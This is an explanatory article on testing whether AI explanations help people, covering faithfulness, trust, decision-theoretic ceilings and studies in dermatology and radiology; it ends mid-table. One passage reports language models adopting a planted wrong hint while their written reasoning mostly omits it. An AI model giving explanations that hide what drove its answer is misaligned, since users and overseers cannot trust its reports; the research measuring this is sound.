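# Testing whether AI explanations help people: decisions, understanding and trust in clinics and science

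## What it means for an explanation to be useful

Explainable AI is the branch of machine-learning research that tries to make the outputs of AI models understandable to people. In this field, an explanation is information about why a model gave an output, shown to the user alongside that output. People want explanations because the workings of modern models are hard to interpret. For example, a neural network that classifies photographs turns many thousands of pixel values into a probability through a long chain of arithmetic, and the intermediate numbers have no obvious meaning, even to the people who built the network.

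Much of the research concerns models that advise a person who then makes the decision. For example, a dermatologist photographs a suspicious mole, a model returns the probability that it is melanoma, and the dermatologist decides whether to cut it out. Developers add an explanation in the hope that the dermatologist will catch more of the model's mistakes or accept more of its good advice. Scientists hope explanations will give them clues about what a model has found in their data. An explanation can look sensible and do none of this, so researchers have to define "useful" and then test whether the explanation meets that definition.

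### One lesion, five kinds of explanation

In an invented case, a patient has a dark, uneven spot on one shoulder. The doctor photographs it through a dermatoscope, a lighted magnifier that shows structures beneath the skin's surface, and a model returns "melanoma, 80%". Five kinds of explanation could appear next to that number.

A heat map, or saliency map, is an overlay marking the parts of the image that most influenced the model's output. It might show red over the spot's lower left edge. A doctor who finds a genuine warning sign there will assume that the model used it. But *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances trust and confidence in diagnosing melanoma* (Chanda, Hauser and colleagues, 2024) points out that the map shows where the influential pixels are, not why they mattered, and that a ruler or an ink mark in the same area could be the real cause. Heat maps are also poorly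 suited to skin. *Dissection of medical AI reasoning processes via physician and generative-AI collaboration* (DeGrave, Cai and colleagues, 2023) notes that many dermatological signs, such as multiple colours of pigment, overlap in space or spread across the whole image. *Automated Skin Lesion and Cancer Detection Using Computer Vision*, a 2026 review, adds that some maps change substantially after tiny changes to the picture.

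Feature attribution gives each input a score for how much it contributed to the output. It suits models with named inputs, so suppose the model works from a list of measurements instead of a photograph. LIME fits a simple model that imitates the complicated one for cases close to this patient. SHAP uses Shapley values from game theory. An input's score is the average change in the output when that input is added, taken over every order in which the inputs could be added. The scores add up to the gap between this patient's output and the model's average output. If the average is 30% and this patient's output is 80%, the 50-point gap might split into +25 for diameter, +20 for recent growth, +10 for age and −5 for body site. Afolabi, Afolabi and colleagues (2026), in *Faithful or Just Plausible?*, caution that such scores show which features mattered but not the association the model learned.

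Image retrieval software could also show the doctor similar cases. It searches an archive for photographs that the network represents in much the same way as the patient's, and displays them with their known diagnoses. *Saliency-Enhanced Content-Based Image Retrieval for Diagnosis Support in Dermatology Consultation* compares this to an automated search of the literature. The doctor still has to work out alone what makes the cases similar.

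A counterfactual explanation shows how an input would have to differ for the output to change. DeGrave and colleagues trained generative models to alter photographs of lesions until a classifier's output changed. In one example, the "benign" version had lighter, more even pigment and fewer brown spots on the surrounding skin, which suggests that the classifier had been using both the pigment and the spots.

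Lastly, a language model could write its reasons: "The irregular border and the grey area near the centre suggest melanoma." Very different systems can produce such a sentence. In the system that Chanda and colleagues built, the network first looks for listed characteristics, such as thick branched lines or grey patterns, and diagnoses melanoma if it detects at least two. The text then lists the characteristics that led to the diagnosis. A general-purpose language model generates its reasons as more text, which need not match the computation that led to its answer.

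### Four claims that pass for one

A developer who calls one of these explanations good may be making any of four claims:

- The explanation is faithful, meaning that it accurately describes what the model computed.
- People who see it understand the model better. Researchers often test this by asking them to predict the model's outputs, an ability called simulatability.
- People trust the model appropriately: more where it is reliable, less where it isn't. Trust is an attitude, usually measured by questionnaire, whereas reliance is what people actually do with the advice.
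- People make better decisions than they would with the model's output alone.

Each of these can hold while others fail.

Faithfulness is easy to confuse with plausibility, which is how convincing people find an explanation. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, argue that tests of faithfulness should not involve human judgement, since a person who could tell whether an explanation matched the model would not need the explanation. Evaluators can instead erase the words or pixels that an explanation ranks highest and check whether the output changes. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) still describes validating faithfulness as an open problem, because the available tests rest on different assumptions and their results can vary across tasks and models.

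An explanation can be faithful to the model and still look absurd. *Association Between Surgical Skin Markings in Dermoscopic Images and Diagnostic Performance* (2019) tested a commercially approved melanoma classifier on photographs of 130 lesions with and without violet surgical ink. The ink cut the classifier's specificity, the share of harmless moles it correctly cleared, from 84.1% to 45.8%. Heat maps linked the false alarms to the ink. No dermatologist would accept ink as a sign of cancer, but the maps seem to have described the model's behaviour correctly, and they exposed a serious fault.

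The opposite failure is a plausible explanation with only a loose connection to the model, and it worries people more now that language models write explanations by default. Afolabi and colleagues tested three 2025 models, GPT-5, Claude 4.1 Opus and Gemini 2.5 Pro, on 100 medical exam questions. They asked each model for its reasoning steps and the passage of the question behind each step, then removed those passages one at a time. Only about 10% of the deletions changed the answer. This is weaker evidence of a loose connection than it may seem, because a doctor who lost one clue out of five would often keep the same diagnosis too, and the researchers treat the figure as a lower bound. Their other test gave stronger evidence. When they added a hint naming a wrong option, the models chose that option 74% to 85% of the time. GPT-5 and Gemini almost never mentioned the hint in their explanations,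 and Claude mentioned it in about half of the cases. In a separate exercise with patients' questions, ten lay raters scored all three models' answers favourably and similarly, while five physicians saw clear differences between them.

*A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) reaches a more favourable conclusion using a different test, which is whether a model's explanation of one answer helps other AI models predict its behaviour. On average it did, although for some combinations of model and dataset the gain was indistinguishable from zero. About 7% of explanations from frontier models misled every predictor, compared with about 15% for small models. These results are compatible with those of Afolabi and colleagues, because an explanation can omit a decisive hint in one case and still contain information about what the model usually does.

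Even a perfectly faithful explanation may not help people understand a model. *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, 2018) reports experiments in which a total of 3,800 people estimated apartment prices with a model's help. The model was a weighted sum of either two or eight features. Some participants saw the weights, which are a fully faithful explanation of such a model, and others saw a black box, but everyone saw the same predictions. People who saw two features and their weights were best at predicting the model's output. In an unplanned analysis, people who saw eight features and their weights did worst.

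In the same experiments, understanding the model better did not lead to better decisions. The people who could best predict the two-feature model did not follow its good advice more closely than others. People who saw the model's weights were also worse at correcting it on odd apartments, such as one with more bathrooms than bedrooms, where its estimate was far too high. Information overload seems to have been the cause, because the difference nearly vanished once people saw a note that the apartment was unusual.

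Explanations can raise people's trust in an AI with no clear gain in accuracy. Chanda and colleagues had 116 clinicians tell melanomas from ordinary moles, first with only the AI's diagnosis and then with its explanations as well. The explanations raised trust scores by 17.5% and the clinicians' confidence in their own diagnoses by 12.3%. Accuracy went from 72.3% to 73.2%, a difference that chance could easily produce. It is doubtful that the extra trust was appropriate, because agreement with the AI's wrong diagnoses also rose, from 63% to 67.9%, though this too was within the range of chance. *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances melanoma diagnosis accuracy* (Chanda, Haggenmueller and colleagues, 2025), a follow-up with 76 dermatologists, did find a gain in accuracy, from 79.9% to 82.7%. In both studies, participants saw the explanations after they had already diagnosed the same images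 with the AI's help, so the second look may account for part of any change.

Well-placed trust can also fail to change decisions. A doctor may correctly judge that a model is reliable for spots on the back and unreliable for spots on the face, yet still remove every doubtful spot in both places, because missing a melanoma is much worse than removing a harmless spot.

People can also make better decisions with a false explanation. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a text classifier with a rigged heat map that highlights random meaningful words when the classifier is right and random punctuation when it is wrong. Users learn to reject the classifier's advice when punctuation is highlighted, so their trust becomes appropriate and their decisions improve, although they still know nothing about how the classifier works.

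In *Human–computer collaboration for skin cancer recognition* (2020), Tschandl, Rinner, Kittler and colleagues noticed that a network's heat maps for pigmented actinic keratosis, a lesion caused by sun exposure, extended unusually far into the surrounding skin. They guessed that the network was using sun damage there as a clue, and taught medical students to look for it. The students' rate of correct diagnoses for that lesion rose from 32.5% to 47.3%. Looking for sun damage helped the students whether or not the network had used it, which the heat maps alone could not establish.

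### Three levels of evaluation

*Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning* (Doshi-Velez and Kim, 2017) sorts tests of explanations by how close they come to real use.

Application-grounded evaluation tests explanations with real users doing real tasks. For the melanoma model, dermatologists would diagnose patients with and without the explanation, and the researchers would count errors. Doshi-Velez and Kim also include experiments in which experts do a shortened or partial version of the task. Both melanoma studies belong here because the participants were clinicians, but they judged photographs and no patient's treatment depended on the answer. Doshi-Velez and Kim recommend human explanations as a baseline, since a model's explanation that helps less than a colleague's has room to improve. This level of evaluation tests the developer's actual goal, but it is slow and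 expensive, and specialists have little time to spare.

Human-grounded evaluation uses simplified tasks that lay people can do. Participants might pick the better of two explanations, predict the model's output from an input and an explanation, or say what would have to change for the output to change. The apartment experiments are an example. This approach suits general questions, such as which format people grasp fastest under time pressure, but simplifying the task may remove whatever made the real one hard.

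Functionally-grounded evaluation replaces human participants with a computed score that serves as a proxy for quality, such as how few features a counterfactual changes or how far the model's output falls as the top-ranked pixels are removed. Doshi-Velez and Kim think it fits best when a type of explanation has already been shown to work in tests with people. They also accept it when a method is immature or when experiments on people would be unethical.

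Scores of this sort are easy to compute, so it matters whether they track how explanations affect people. *What I Cannot Predict, I Do Not Understand* (2021) points out that the heat map with the best faithfulness score in a pixel-removal test may not be of practical use to anybody. In *Do Metrics for Counterfactual Explanations Align with User Perception?*, Liedeker, Ell and colleagues (2026) computed seven standard scores for 85 counterfactual explanations about mushrooms, obesity and heart disease, and asked 167 people to rate the same explanations for qualities such as understandability and plausibility. The correlations between scores and ratings were generally weak and differed across datasets, and combining several scores did not reliably help. With only 25 or 30 explanations per dataset, the study could dependably detect only strong correlations, so it may have missed moderate ones.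 Even a perfect match between scores and ratings would not have shown whether the explanations improved people's decisions.

### How rarely researchers test explanations on people

Suh, Hurley and colleagues (2025), in *Fewer Than 1% of Explainable AI Papers Validate Explainability with Humans*, tried to measure how much of the literature involves people. They spent three months with a professional librarian refining two searches of Scopus, a large database of scientific papers that includes preprints. The broad search looked in titles and abstracts for the abbreviation XAI, or for words like "explainable", "interpretable" or "transparent" beside "AI" or "machine learning". It returned 18,254 papers. The narrow search also required a word such as "human" or "user" just before a word such as "experiment", "evaluation", "feedback" or "interview". It returned 253.

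Three people scored each of the 253 papers. They set aside 16 as off topic, found some evaluation with humans in 128, and found none in the remaining 109. Even among on-topic papers whose abstracts used the language of human testing, only 54% had done any. The 128 papers make up 0.7% of the full set of 18,254. Among the 109 without human evaluation, some authors claimed that their method was explainable by design, and others had compared its output with labels that humans had made earlier.

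That last figure is almost certainly too low. The team read only the 253 papers and counted the other 18,001 as untested from their titles and abstracts. The search terms don't include "study", so the narrow search misses abstracts that mention a "user study" but contain none of the listed terms. It also misses abstracts that mention only "clinicians". The broad search would catch the abstract of the 2024 melanoma paper, which had 116 participants, but the narrow one would miss it. Both searches excluded review articles, workshop papers and anything not in English. The broad set also contains some work that arguably needs no user test, such as papers that use explanations to find a scientific principle that specialists can then check.

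Suh and colleagues answer that even a tenfold undercount would put the share of papers that test explanations with people at only 7%. But they also cite Nauta and co-authors' survey of 300 papers from leading AI conferences, which found that one in five included an evaluation with users. The two samples differ, and the higher figure is probably more accurate for papers that propose a new explanation method. By either figure, most papers on explanations do not test them with people.

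The 128 papers that involved people vary a lot in quality. Thirteen gave no number of participants and three gave only an approximate one. Some relied on two or three domain experts. Many recruited college students, sometimes for tools meant for doctors, pilots or cybersecurity specialists. Many did not disclose the participants' expertise or their relationship to the authors. That relationship matters because colleagues have reasons to answer favorably. The questions were often weak too. Many evaluations asked whether participants found the output explainable, yes or no, or had them choose between the new method and an obviously defective alternative. Such questions measure plausibility, and a paper that asked nothing else still counts among the 128.

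## Choosing the task and checking that an explanation could help

In *Explanations are a Means to an End*, Guo, Ustun and Hullman (2025) propose that a developer first name a decision that the explanation should improve, then calculate how much improvement is possible before showing the explanation to anyone. Asking people whether an output is explainable, by contrast, doesn't specify what they should use the explanation for. In a blog post about the work, *Why does explainable AI miss the mark?*, Hullman writes that experiments often find that explanations barely help. Without the calculation, nobody can tell whether the explanation was poor or the task left no room for improvement.

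### Stating the claim as a decision problem

The claim "This heat map helps doctors" is too vague to test. Guo and colleagues restate such claims as decision problems. The states are the possible facts that the decision-maker doesn't know, such as whether a patient has a disease. The actions are the available choices. A utility function scores every combination of action and state. The signal is everything the decision-maker sees: the case, the model's prediction and perhaps an explanation. Researchers also need data on how often each signal occurs with each state and how common each state is overall.

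Their main example is a doctor deciding whether to do a biopsy. A biopsy scores 1 if the disease is present and 0 if it is not, because the patient went through an unnecessary invasive procedure. Doing no biopsy scores a fixed amount between 0 and 1, whether or not the patient has the disease. The expected score of a biopsy equals the patient's probability of disease, so if the fixed score is 0.5, a biopsy is the better choice whenever that probability is above 50%. The fixed score therefore sets the level of risk above which doctors should do a biopsy.

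Participants in an experiment also need to know what problem they are being asked to solve. Hullman, Kale and Hartline (2024), in *Decision Theoretic Foundations for Experiments Evaluating Human Decisions*, argue that researchers can call people's decisions flawed only if an ideal reasoner could have found the best choice from the information the participants had. That information must include the scoring rule and some indication of how common each state is. A participant who doesn't know how the researchers weigh a missed disease against a needless biopsy may be solving a different problem from the one the researchers score. Of 46 recent studies of AI-assisted decisions, 39 drew conclusions about flaws in people's decisions, but only 10 of those 39 gave participants enough information in at least one condition.

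Hullman and colleagues also separate good decisions from lucky ones. They would compare a person's choice with the best choice given the information available, regardless of the outcome. For example, taking an umbrella because the forecast says rain is not a mistake, even if the day stays dry.

### How much better could the decisions be?

Suppose that 30% of patients in the biopsy example have the disease. The best possible score depends on what the decision-maker knows. It is the average score, over all patients, of an ideal reasoner who works out each patient's probability of disease from the available information and picks the action with the higher expected score.

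With no information about individual patients, the reasoner has to treat everyone alike. Doing a biopsy on everyone scores 0.30 on average and doing none scores 0.50, so the baseline is 0.50. With perfect information, the reasoner does a biopsy on exactly the 30% who are ill, which scores 0.3 × 1 + 0.7 × 0.5 = 0.65.

Now suppose the reasoner also has a model whose risk score puts 40% of patients at 60% risk and the other 60% at 10% risk. The reasoner does a biopsy only on the high-risk group, and the average score is 0.4 × 0.6 + 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.54. The patients' scans might also contain information that the risk score doesn't capture. For example, of the 40 in every 100 patients whom the model puts at high risk, a perfect reading of the scans might show that 25 have a 90% risk and the other 15 only a 10% risk. A reasoner who could read the scans perfectly would do biopsies on just those 25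 and score 0.25 × 0.9 + 0.75 × 0.5 = 0.60.

| What the ideal reasoner knows | Biopsies per 100 patients | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| Only that 30% of patients are ill | 0 | 0.50 |
| The model's risk score | 40 | 0.54 |
| Everything in the scans | 25 | 0.60 |
| Who is ill | 30 | 0.65 |

Guo and colleagues define the theoretic value of explanation as the best score with the case information minus the best score without it, which here is 0.60 − 0.50 = 0.10. The remaining 0.05 can't be gained, because the scans don't contain enough information to decide every case.

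People will already capture part of that gap on their own. To measure how much, researchers collect people's decisions without the explanation and calculate how well an ideal reasoner could do by seeing only those decisions. If doctors just followed the risk score, the ideal reasoner would score 0.54, and the potential human-complementary value, the part still to be gained, would be 0.06. This method measures how much information people's decisions contain, which is different from how well people scored. If doctors did biopsies on exactly the wrong patients, their decisions would still count as highly informative, because an ideal reasoner would do the opposite.

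The last quantity, the behavioural value, is the effect of showing the explanation, measured in a randomised experiment. Suppose a heat map leads doctors to spare 5 of the 15 patients whom the model had wrongly grouped with the high-risk ones. They now do 35 biopsies and score 0.56, a gain of 0.02. This gain is small, but it is a third of the 0.06 that was available, and a better explanation or some training might achieve some of the remaining 0.04.

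The value of explanation depends on the utilities. If doing no biopsy scored 0.05 instead of 0.5, doctors should biopsy anyone with a risk above 5%. Even the low-risk patients have a 10% risk, so the best policy would be to biopsy everyone, with or without the scans, and the value of explanation would fall to zero. The doctor described earlier, who removes every doubtful spot, is in this position. When researchers are unsure of the right threshold, Guo and colleagues suggest repeating the calculation across the full range and reporting the worst case.

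### An estimate from chest radiographs

In an example with real data, Guo and colleagues used MIMIC, a collection of hospital records and chest radiographs. The unknown state was whether a patient had cardiac dysfunction, which they determined from two blood tests. As before, the baseline of doing no biopsy scored 0.5. The case information raised the best possible score by about 0.12, or roughly 25% of the baseline. Each corrected decision is worth 0.5 under this rule, so the gain equals a net 24 better decisions per 100 patients.

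The percentage depends on where the scale starts, so it is less meaningful than it looks. In the invented example, researchers could instead score a missed disease as 0, leaving a healthy patient alone as 1 and any biopsy as 0.5. The best decision for every patient would stay the same, and so would the gaps, but the baseline would rise from 0.50 to 0.70, making the same gain a smaller percentage of the baseline.

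Guo and colleagues also generated four kinds of explanation for a model that predicted cardiac dysfunction from the radiographs: LIME, SHAP, the most similar case with the same prediction, and the most similar case with the opposite prediction. The similar cases carried more information about the patient's condition than LIME or SHAP, but all four carried far less than the full case, so a doctor would still have to get most of the information from the case itself.

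Their estimate of what doctors already capture is harder to believe. No doctor had made a biopsy decision for the study, so the researchers produced yes-or-no decisions by applying a rule to findings in the radiologists' reports. The gap that remained after those decisions was again about 0.12, which would mean the radiologists had captured almost nothing. Guo, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Explaining and Improving Information Complementarities in Multi-Agent Decision-making*, used the text of radiologists' reports from the same collection, with the same two blood tests, and found that the reports contained useful information that five image models had missed. The yes-or-no rule probably discarded most of what the radiologists knew.

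Images also make the ceiling hard to estimate, because no two are identical. If every radiograph appears once in the data, a reasoner who has memorised the data knows every diagnosis and scores perfectly. To prevent this, Guo and colleagues group similar cases into clusters, estimate the probability of disease in each cluster from one part of the data, and check the resulting decisions on the rest. They reject any grouping that scores more than 0.01 higher on the first part than on the rest. But clustering discards detail, so a doctor who looks at the original image could beat the estimated ceiling. For a strict comparison, participants would also have to work from the simplified cases, which is not how radiologists normally work.

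Doctors may also know things that are not in the data, such as how breathless the patient was on arrival. Researchers can check for this by giving the ideal reasoner the doctors' decisions as well as the model's inputs. If the best score rises, the doctors had extra information and the ceiling has to include it.

### Why an ideal reasoner gains nothing from an explanation

None of these ceilings depends on which explanation the doctor sees. Hullman's *Interpretability research already has a framework for actionability. It's called decision theory* describes the upper bound as a property of the task, not of the explanation method. This follows because an ideal reasoner who already has the case and the model's prediction gains nothing from an explanation. Guo and colleagues prove this result, which *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (2024) had noted in passing.

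The proof is short. Call the case information x, the prediction ŷ, the explanation z and the unknown state s. Software computes z from x and ŷ, so anyone who has x and ŷ could run the same software and get z. Learning z therefore leaves the probabilities unchanged:

P(s | x, ŷ, z) = P(s | x, ŷ)

With the same probabilities, the reasoner picks the same action and gets the same score. Economists call z a garbling of x and ŷ because someone could produce z from them without knowing anything more about s. A theorem David Blackwell published in the early 1950s implies that a garbling is never more useful than the original, whatever the decision. By the same argument, the prediction also adds nothing if the reasoner sees every input that the model used.

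In the biopsy example, the value of an explanation depends on what information the reasoner has. A reasoner who can read the scans perfectly already knows which 25 of the 40 high-risk patients are at 90% and which 15 are at 10%, and no heat map can improve on that. With only the risk score, the reasoner's performance drops to 0.54, and an explanation that distinguished the 25 from the 15 would be worth 0.06. Similarly, a nurse who receives an alert without the blood results behind it would learn something new from a list of the results that triggered it.

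The proof also assumes that the reasoner knows how often disease occurs in every kind of case. Real doctors don't know this, so they can learn from similar cases with known diagnoses. The proof further assumes that the explanation draws only on the case and the prediction. A system that looked up the patient's old records while writing its reasons would be adding evidence. The result still holds when a language model generates reasons by random sampling, as long as the randomness is unrelated to the disease.

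Guo and colleagues accept that people are nothing like this reasoner. They argue that anyone who expects explanations to help is assuming that people use the available information imperfectly, and that the useful question is how. Some people perceive the information in a case imprecisely. A heat map could help them notice a faint border that is already in the image. Others have the right probabilities but choose badly, perhaps because they are short of time. An explanation may help them judge whether the prediction is right. They can compare the features it highlights with those they would have used themselves, and discount the prediction if the explanation highlights a ruler.

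That comparison requires some prior knowledge. A person who knows nothing about skin or the model's record has no grounds for accepting or rejecting a heat map. They would need to be told directly how likely the prediction is to be correct.

It also follows that information can help even if it isn't specific to the patient being assessed. A notice that the model is often wrong is the same for every patient, so it carries no information about whether a particular patient is ill. It could still improve decisions by leading doctors to rely more on their own examination. Guo and colleagues use this point to dispute Fok and Weld's argument that explanations help only if they let people verify the model's recommendation.

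The calculation is most useful for ruling tasks out. If the ceiling is barely above the baseline, an experiment on that task will reveal little about any explanation, while a high ceiling shows only that there is something to gain. The exception is when people do worse than the no-information baseline, because seeing an explanation can then improve their performance by more than the whole gap between baseline and ceiling. Guo and colleagues regard this as a sign of a badly designed task, because telling participants how common the disease is might have helped them too.

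### Fake reviews and sentiment

Guo and colleagues applied their measures to two older experiments in which explanations had very different effects. In *On Human Predictions with Explanations and Predictions of Machine Learning Models* (Lai and Tan, 2018), online workers judged whether hotel reviews were genuine or fake. Half of the reviews were fake, and unaided workers were right 51.1% of the time, no better than guessing. The model was right 87% of the time. Accuracy was 61.9% for workers who saw the model's label, 69.7% for those who also saw two similar reviews, one genuine and one fake, and 72.5% for those who saw the label and a heat map of the ten most heavily weighted words.

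*Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (Bansal, Wu and colleagues, 2020) had workers judge whether reviews of beers and books were positive or negative. The study used unambiguous reviews on which the model was right 84% of the time, close to people's own accuracy. On the beer reviews, workers were right 82% of the time unaided, 89% with the model's label and confidence, and 88% when the software also highlighted the words that had most influenced the label. Workers did no better when the software highlighted evidence for both answers or when a human expert chose the highlights.

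In the reanalysis, heat maps improved detection of fake reviews by 10 percentage points (95% interval 7 to 13), and showing similar reviews improved it by 8 points (4 to 11). In the sentiment task, the four types of explanation changed accuracy by −2 to +1 points across two sets of reviews.

Much of this contrast comes from how much room people had to improve. Without explanations, people's decisions about fake reviews captured only about a fifth of the available gap. Heat maps and similar reviews contained, on their own, between about a quarter and two fifths of what those decisions had missed. In the sentiment task, people were already near 90% on the beer reviews, and the explanations contained almost nothing that their decisions lacked, except, in part, for one type on the book reviews. Most people can tell whether a beer review is positive, and they would have noticed the highlighted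 words anyway. Guo and colleagues conclude that their calculation would have predicted the disappointing result if done in advance.

The reanalysis came afterwards, though, and covered only two experiments. It left out a third task that Bansal and colleagues had run, which fits the account less well. That task used logic questions from the American law school admission test, on which people had scored 67% unaided in a pilot. Seeing the model's advice and confidence raised accuracy by about a fifth, but people still got many questions wrong, so there was room for explanations to help. Yet explanations taken from a test-preparation book or written by a researcher brought no significant gain over showing the confidence. One possible reason is that the researcher had written a supporting argument for every option, including the wrong ones.

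Persuasion could also explain the gains on fake reviews. The model was so much better than the workers that anything that made them follow it more often would have raised their accuracy. In the reanalysis, control heat maps of randomly chosen words produced a gain of 7 points. In the original experiment, workers who saw the label and a statement that the model was 87% accurate, with no explanation, scored 74.6%, slightly more than those with the real heat map. All of these groups did worse than the model alone. Bansal and colleagues found the same pattern in eight earlier studies, where explanations brought people's performance closer to the AI's but the AI alone would have done better. On such a task, people do best by always agreeing with the model, so an improvement cannot show that an explanation helped them recognise its mistakes. A better task is one in which people and the model are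 similarly accurate but make different errors.

Guo, Wu and colleagues tested the idea in a preregistered experiment. They asked 421 people to estimate the prices of 12 houses from six features, then revise their estimates after seeing an AI's. The researchers made two of the features, the year of remodelling and the quality of the materials, unreadable by labelling them "Feature X" and "Feature Y" and rescaling their values. One AI used all six features and the other used only the four readable ones. The researchers added noise to keep the six-feature AI from being noticeably more accurate, and the two AIs' average errors were 14.3% and 14.5%. The six-feature AI could add information that people could not get from the features themselves, but it reduced their errors only slightly more than the four-feature AI did, by 6.24 percentage points compared with 5.96.

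The explanations made a bigger difference. With the six-feature AI, people who saw ordinary SHAP scores reduced their errors by 5.88 points, about the same as the 5.96 for people who saw only the AI's estimate. A third group, which reduced its errors by 6.94 points, saw SHAP scores with highlights on the features through which the AI added information that people lacked. The researchers had identified these features from estimates that other people made without AI. With the four-feature AI, which had less of that information to highlight, people who saw the highlighted scores reduced their errors by only 5.31 points. The researchers had built the information gap into the task by disguising the features, so the experiment is a proof of concept and does not show how often such gaps occur in practice.

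### Proxy tasks

Because real decisions are expensive to test, many researchers give participants a proxy task, usually predicting the model's output. This is also a decision problem, but the unknown state is the model's output instead of the patient's condition. An explanation can be very informative about the model's output but useless for judging the patient's condition.

Buçinca, Lin and colleagues (2020), in *Proxy Tasks and Subjective Measures Can Be Misleading in Evaluating Explainable AI*, ran both kinds of task with the same materials. Participants saw 24 photographs of plates of food, and a simulated AI judged whether the share of fat in each was above a certain percentage. It was right on 75% of the plates. For half of the plates, the explanation was four photographs that the AI supposedly considered similar, and for the other half it was a list of the main ingredients the AI had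 recognised. The explanations could expose the AI's errors. For example, the similar photographs for a plate of churros with chocolate showed sweet potato fries with barbecue sauce.

In the proxy task, 183 people saw the true fat content and predicted the AI's answer. They were right 64% of the time with both kinds of explanation. They rated their trust in the AI slightly higher when it showed similar photographs (3.55 against 3.40 out of 5), and 62% said they would prefer that version if they had to judge the fat content of food.

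In the decision task, a different group of 102 people judged the fat content themselves. Those without any AI were right 46% of the time, those with only its recommendation 68%, and those who also saw explanations 74%. This time the preferences were reversed. Participants trusted the AI more when it showed ingredient lists than when it showed similar photographs (3.68 against 3.44), and 63% preferred the lists and 68% found them more helpful. But when the AI was wrong, participants were right only 48% of the time with ingredient lists, compared with 63% with similar photographs. When the AI was right, they did about equally well with either format.

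The proxy task did not reveal the difference in catching errors, and participants in the decision task preferred the worse format. Participants in the proxy task preferred the better one, but a developer who followed their preference would have chosen well only by luck, since nothing in their performance supported the choice. The difference also had limited practical importance in this experiment, because the AI was wrong on only a quarter of the plates and overall accuracy did not differ significantly between the formats. The prediction-only group had just 19 people, so the estimate of what explanations added is imprecise. However, Buçinca and colleagues repeated both experiments with almost the same set-up and obtained the same main results.

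*Not All Explanations are Created Equal* (2025) also warns against relying on users' opinions. People scored higher with explanations they could act on than with no explanation, although the difference was not significant. If researchers had only surveyed users, they could have concluded that empty explanations were just as good as ones people could act on.

Buçinca and colleagues think that mental effort explains the reversal. People have to study an AI's explanation to predict its answer, so they prefer the format that is easier to understand. When they are judging the food themselves, they can skim the explanation and accept the AI's answer. A list of ingredients may make the AI look competent without prompting anyone to check its recommendation.

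A smaller study offers some support. Its 11 participants did the decision task while saying their thoughts aloud, a common way to study how people use software. Eight of them preferred the similar photographs, as most people had in the proxy task. Buçinca and colleagues suspect that talking about the explanations made participants pay more attention to them. If so, asking people to think aloud while they make the real decision can produce the same result as the proxy task.

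## Choosing the comparison groups

An experiment measures the combined effect of everything that differs between its groups. If one group of doctors works alone and another sees an AI's diagnosis with an explanation, the second group might do better because of the diagnosis alone. To find out what the explanation added, researchers need a prediction-only group, whose members see the same diagnosis without an explanation.

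*Are Visual Explanations Useful?* (Chu, Roy and Andreas, 2020) reports an experiment that included most of the useful comparisons. The researchers asked 1,058 online workers to guess people's ages from photographs. Some worked alone, some saw a neural network's guess, and some saw the guess with a heat map. Two other groups saw the same guesses with bad heat maps. For one group, the maps came from a second network trained on photographs whose background brightness gave away the age, so they often highlighted the wall behind the person. The other group's maps showed random blobs near the edge of the picture.

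| Groups compared | What the difference measures | Average error in years |
|---|---|---|
| No AI and prediction only | The effect of the prediction | 10.0 and 8.4 |
| Prediction only and prediction with heat map | The effect of adding an explanation | 8.4 and 8.0 |
| Prediction with random heat map and with real heat map | The effect of the explanation's content | 8.7 and 8.0 |
| AI alone and prediction with heat map | Whether the person adds anything | 8.5 and 8.0 |
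| No AI and prediction with heat map | The effect of the whole system | 10.0 and 8.0 |

People who saw the AI's prediction with a heat map had an average error 2.0 years smaller than people without AI, but the prediction alone accounts for 1.6 of those years. A company that compared only these two groups could claim that its heat maps cut errors by a fifth. Even people who saw random blobs had an average error 1.3 years smaller than people without AI. None of the heat maps made a significant difference compared with the prediction alone, though Chu and colleagues had planned the experiment to detect differences of about a year, so they could have missed a real gain of 0.4 years. Another group saw no explanation but was introduced to the AI as a teammate called Pat, with a picture. That group's average error was 8.0 years, the same as with the heat maps.

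The no-AI group is still worth having, because a hospital deciding whether to buy a system wants to know whether doctors do better with the whole system than without it. Calculating the AI-alone score takes almost no extra work, since the researchers already have the predictions. This score shows whether people would have done better by always deferring to the AI, as in the fake-review experiment.

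Some researchers also add a group that sees the explanation without the prediction. Lai and Tan highlighted the influential words in hotel reviews without showing the model's prediction, and participants did only slightly better than those with no help. Some of that gain may have come from a training example, a fake review with many highlighted uses of "my". At least one participant learned from it to look for that word.

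### Three formats of advice for radiologists

Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026), in *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, tested explanations on 101 US radiologists. Each diagnosed the same 20 patients, taken from a series of teaching cases in the *New England Journal of Medicine*. A case consisted of a short description and one or two CT or MRI images, and the radiologists wrote their diagnoses in their own words. The researchers randomly assigned them to four groups. A control group of 24 had no AI. The others saw advice from a 2024 version of GPT-4, an OpenAI language model, in one of three formats:

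- a single diagnosis (24 radiologists), which served as the prediction-only group
- a list of five possible diagnoses in order of likelihood, with a short justification for each (30 radiologists)
- one diagnosis with step-by-step reasons, which the paper calls a chain-of-thought explanation (23 radiologists).

Radiologists who saw step-by-step reasons were right more often than the control group by 12.2 percentage points (95% interval 5.3 to 19.2). Those who saw only a single diagnosis improved on the control group by 5.0 points (−1.8 to 11.8), and those who saw the list by 2.5 (−4.0 to 9.0). The 12.2 points therefore include about 5 that radiologists gained without the reasons. Comparing the step-by-step group with the single-diagnosis group isolates the effect of the reasons, which was 7.2 points (0.3 to 14.2).

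The prediction-only group's advice averaged 63 words and often included a brief rationale or a paraphrase of the case as well as the diagnosis. If this extra text helped, the 7.2-point difference would understate the benefit of explaining.

The 7.2 figure may also be too high. Spitzer and colleagues produced the three formats with three different prompts, and the prompts changed GPT-4's diagnoses as well as its wording. GPT-4 was right on 16 of the 20 cases when it gave step-by-step reasons, on 15 when it gave a single diagnosis, and on 13 when it gave a list, counting only the first diagnosis listed. The radiologists who saw step-by-step reasons therefore also had the most accurate advice.

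| Format | GPT-4's advice was right | Gain over no AI | Radiologists followed wrong advice that came with a wrong explanation | Accuracy on matched cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | – | – | – | 77.6% |
| Single diagnosis | 75% | 5.0 points | 30.6% | 89.6% |
| List of five | 65% (80% if any item counts) | 2.5 points | 80.0% | 95.8% |
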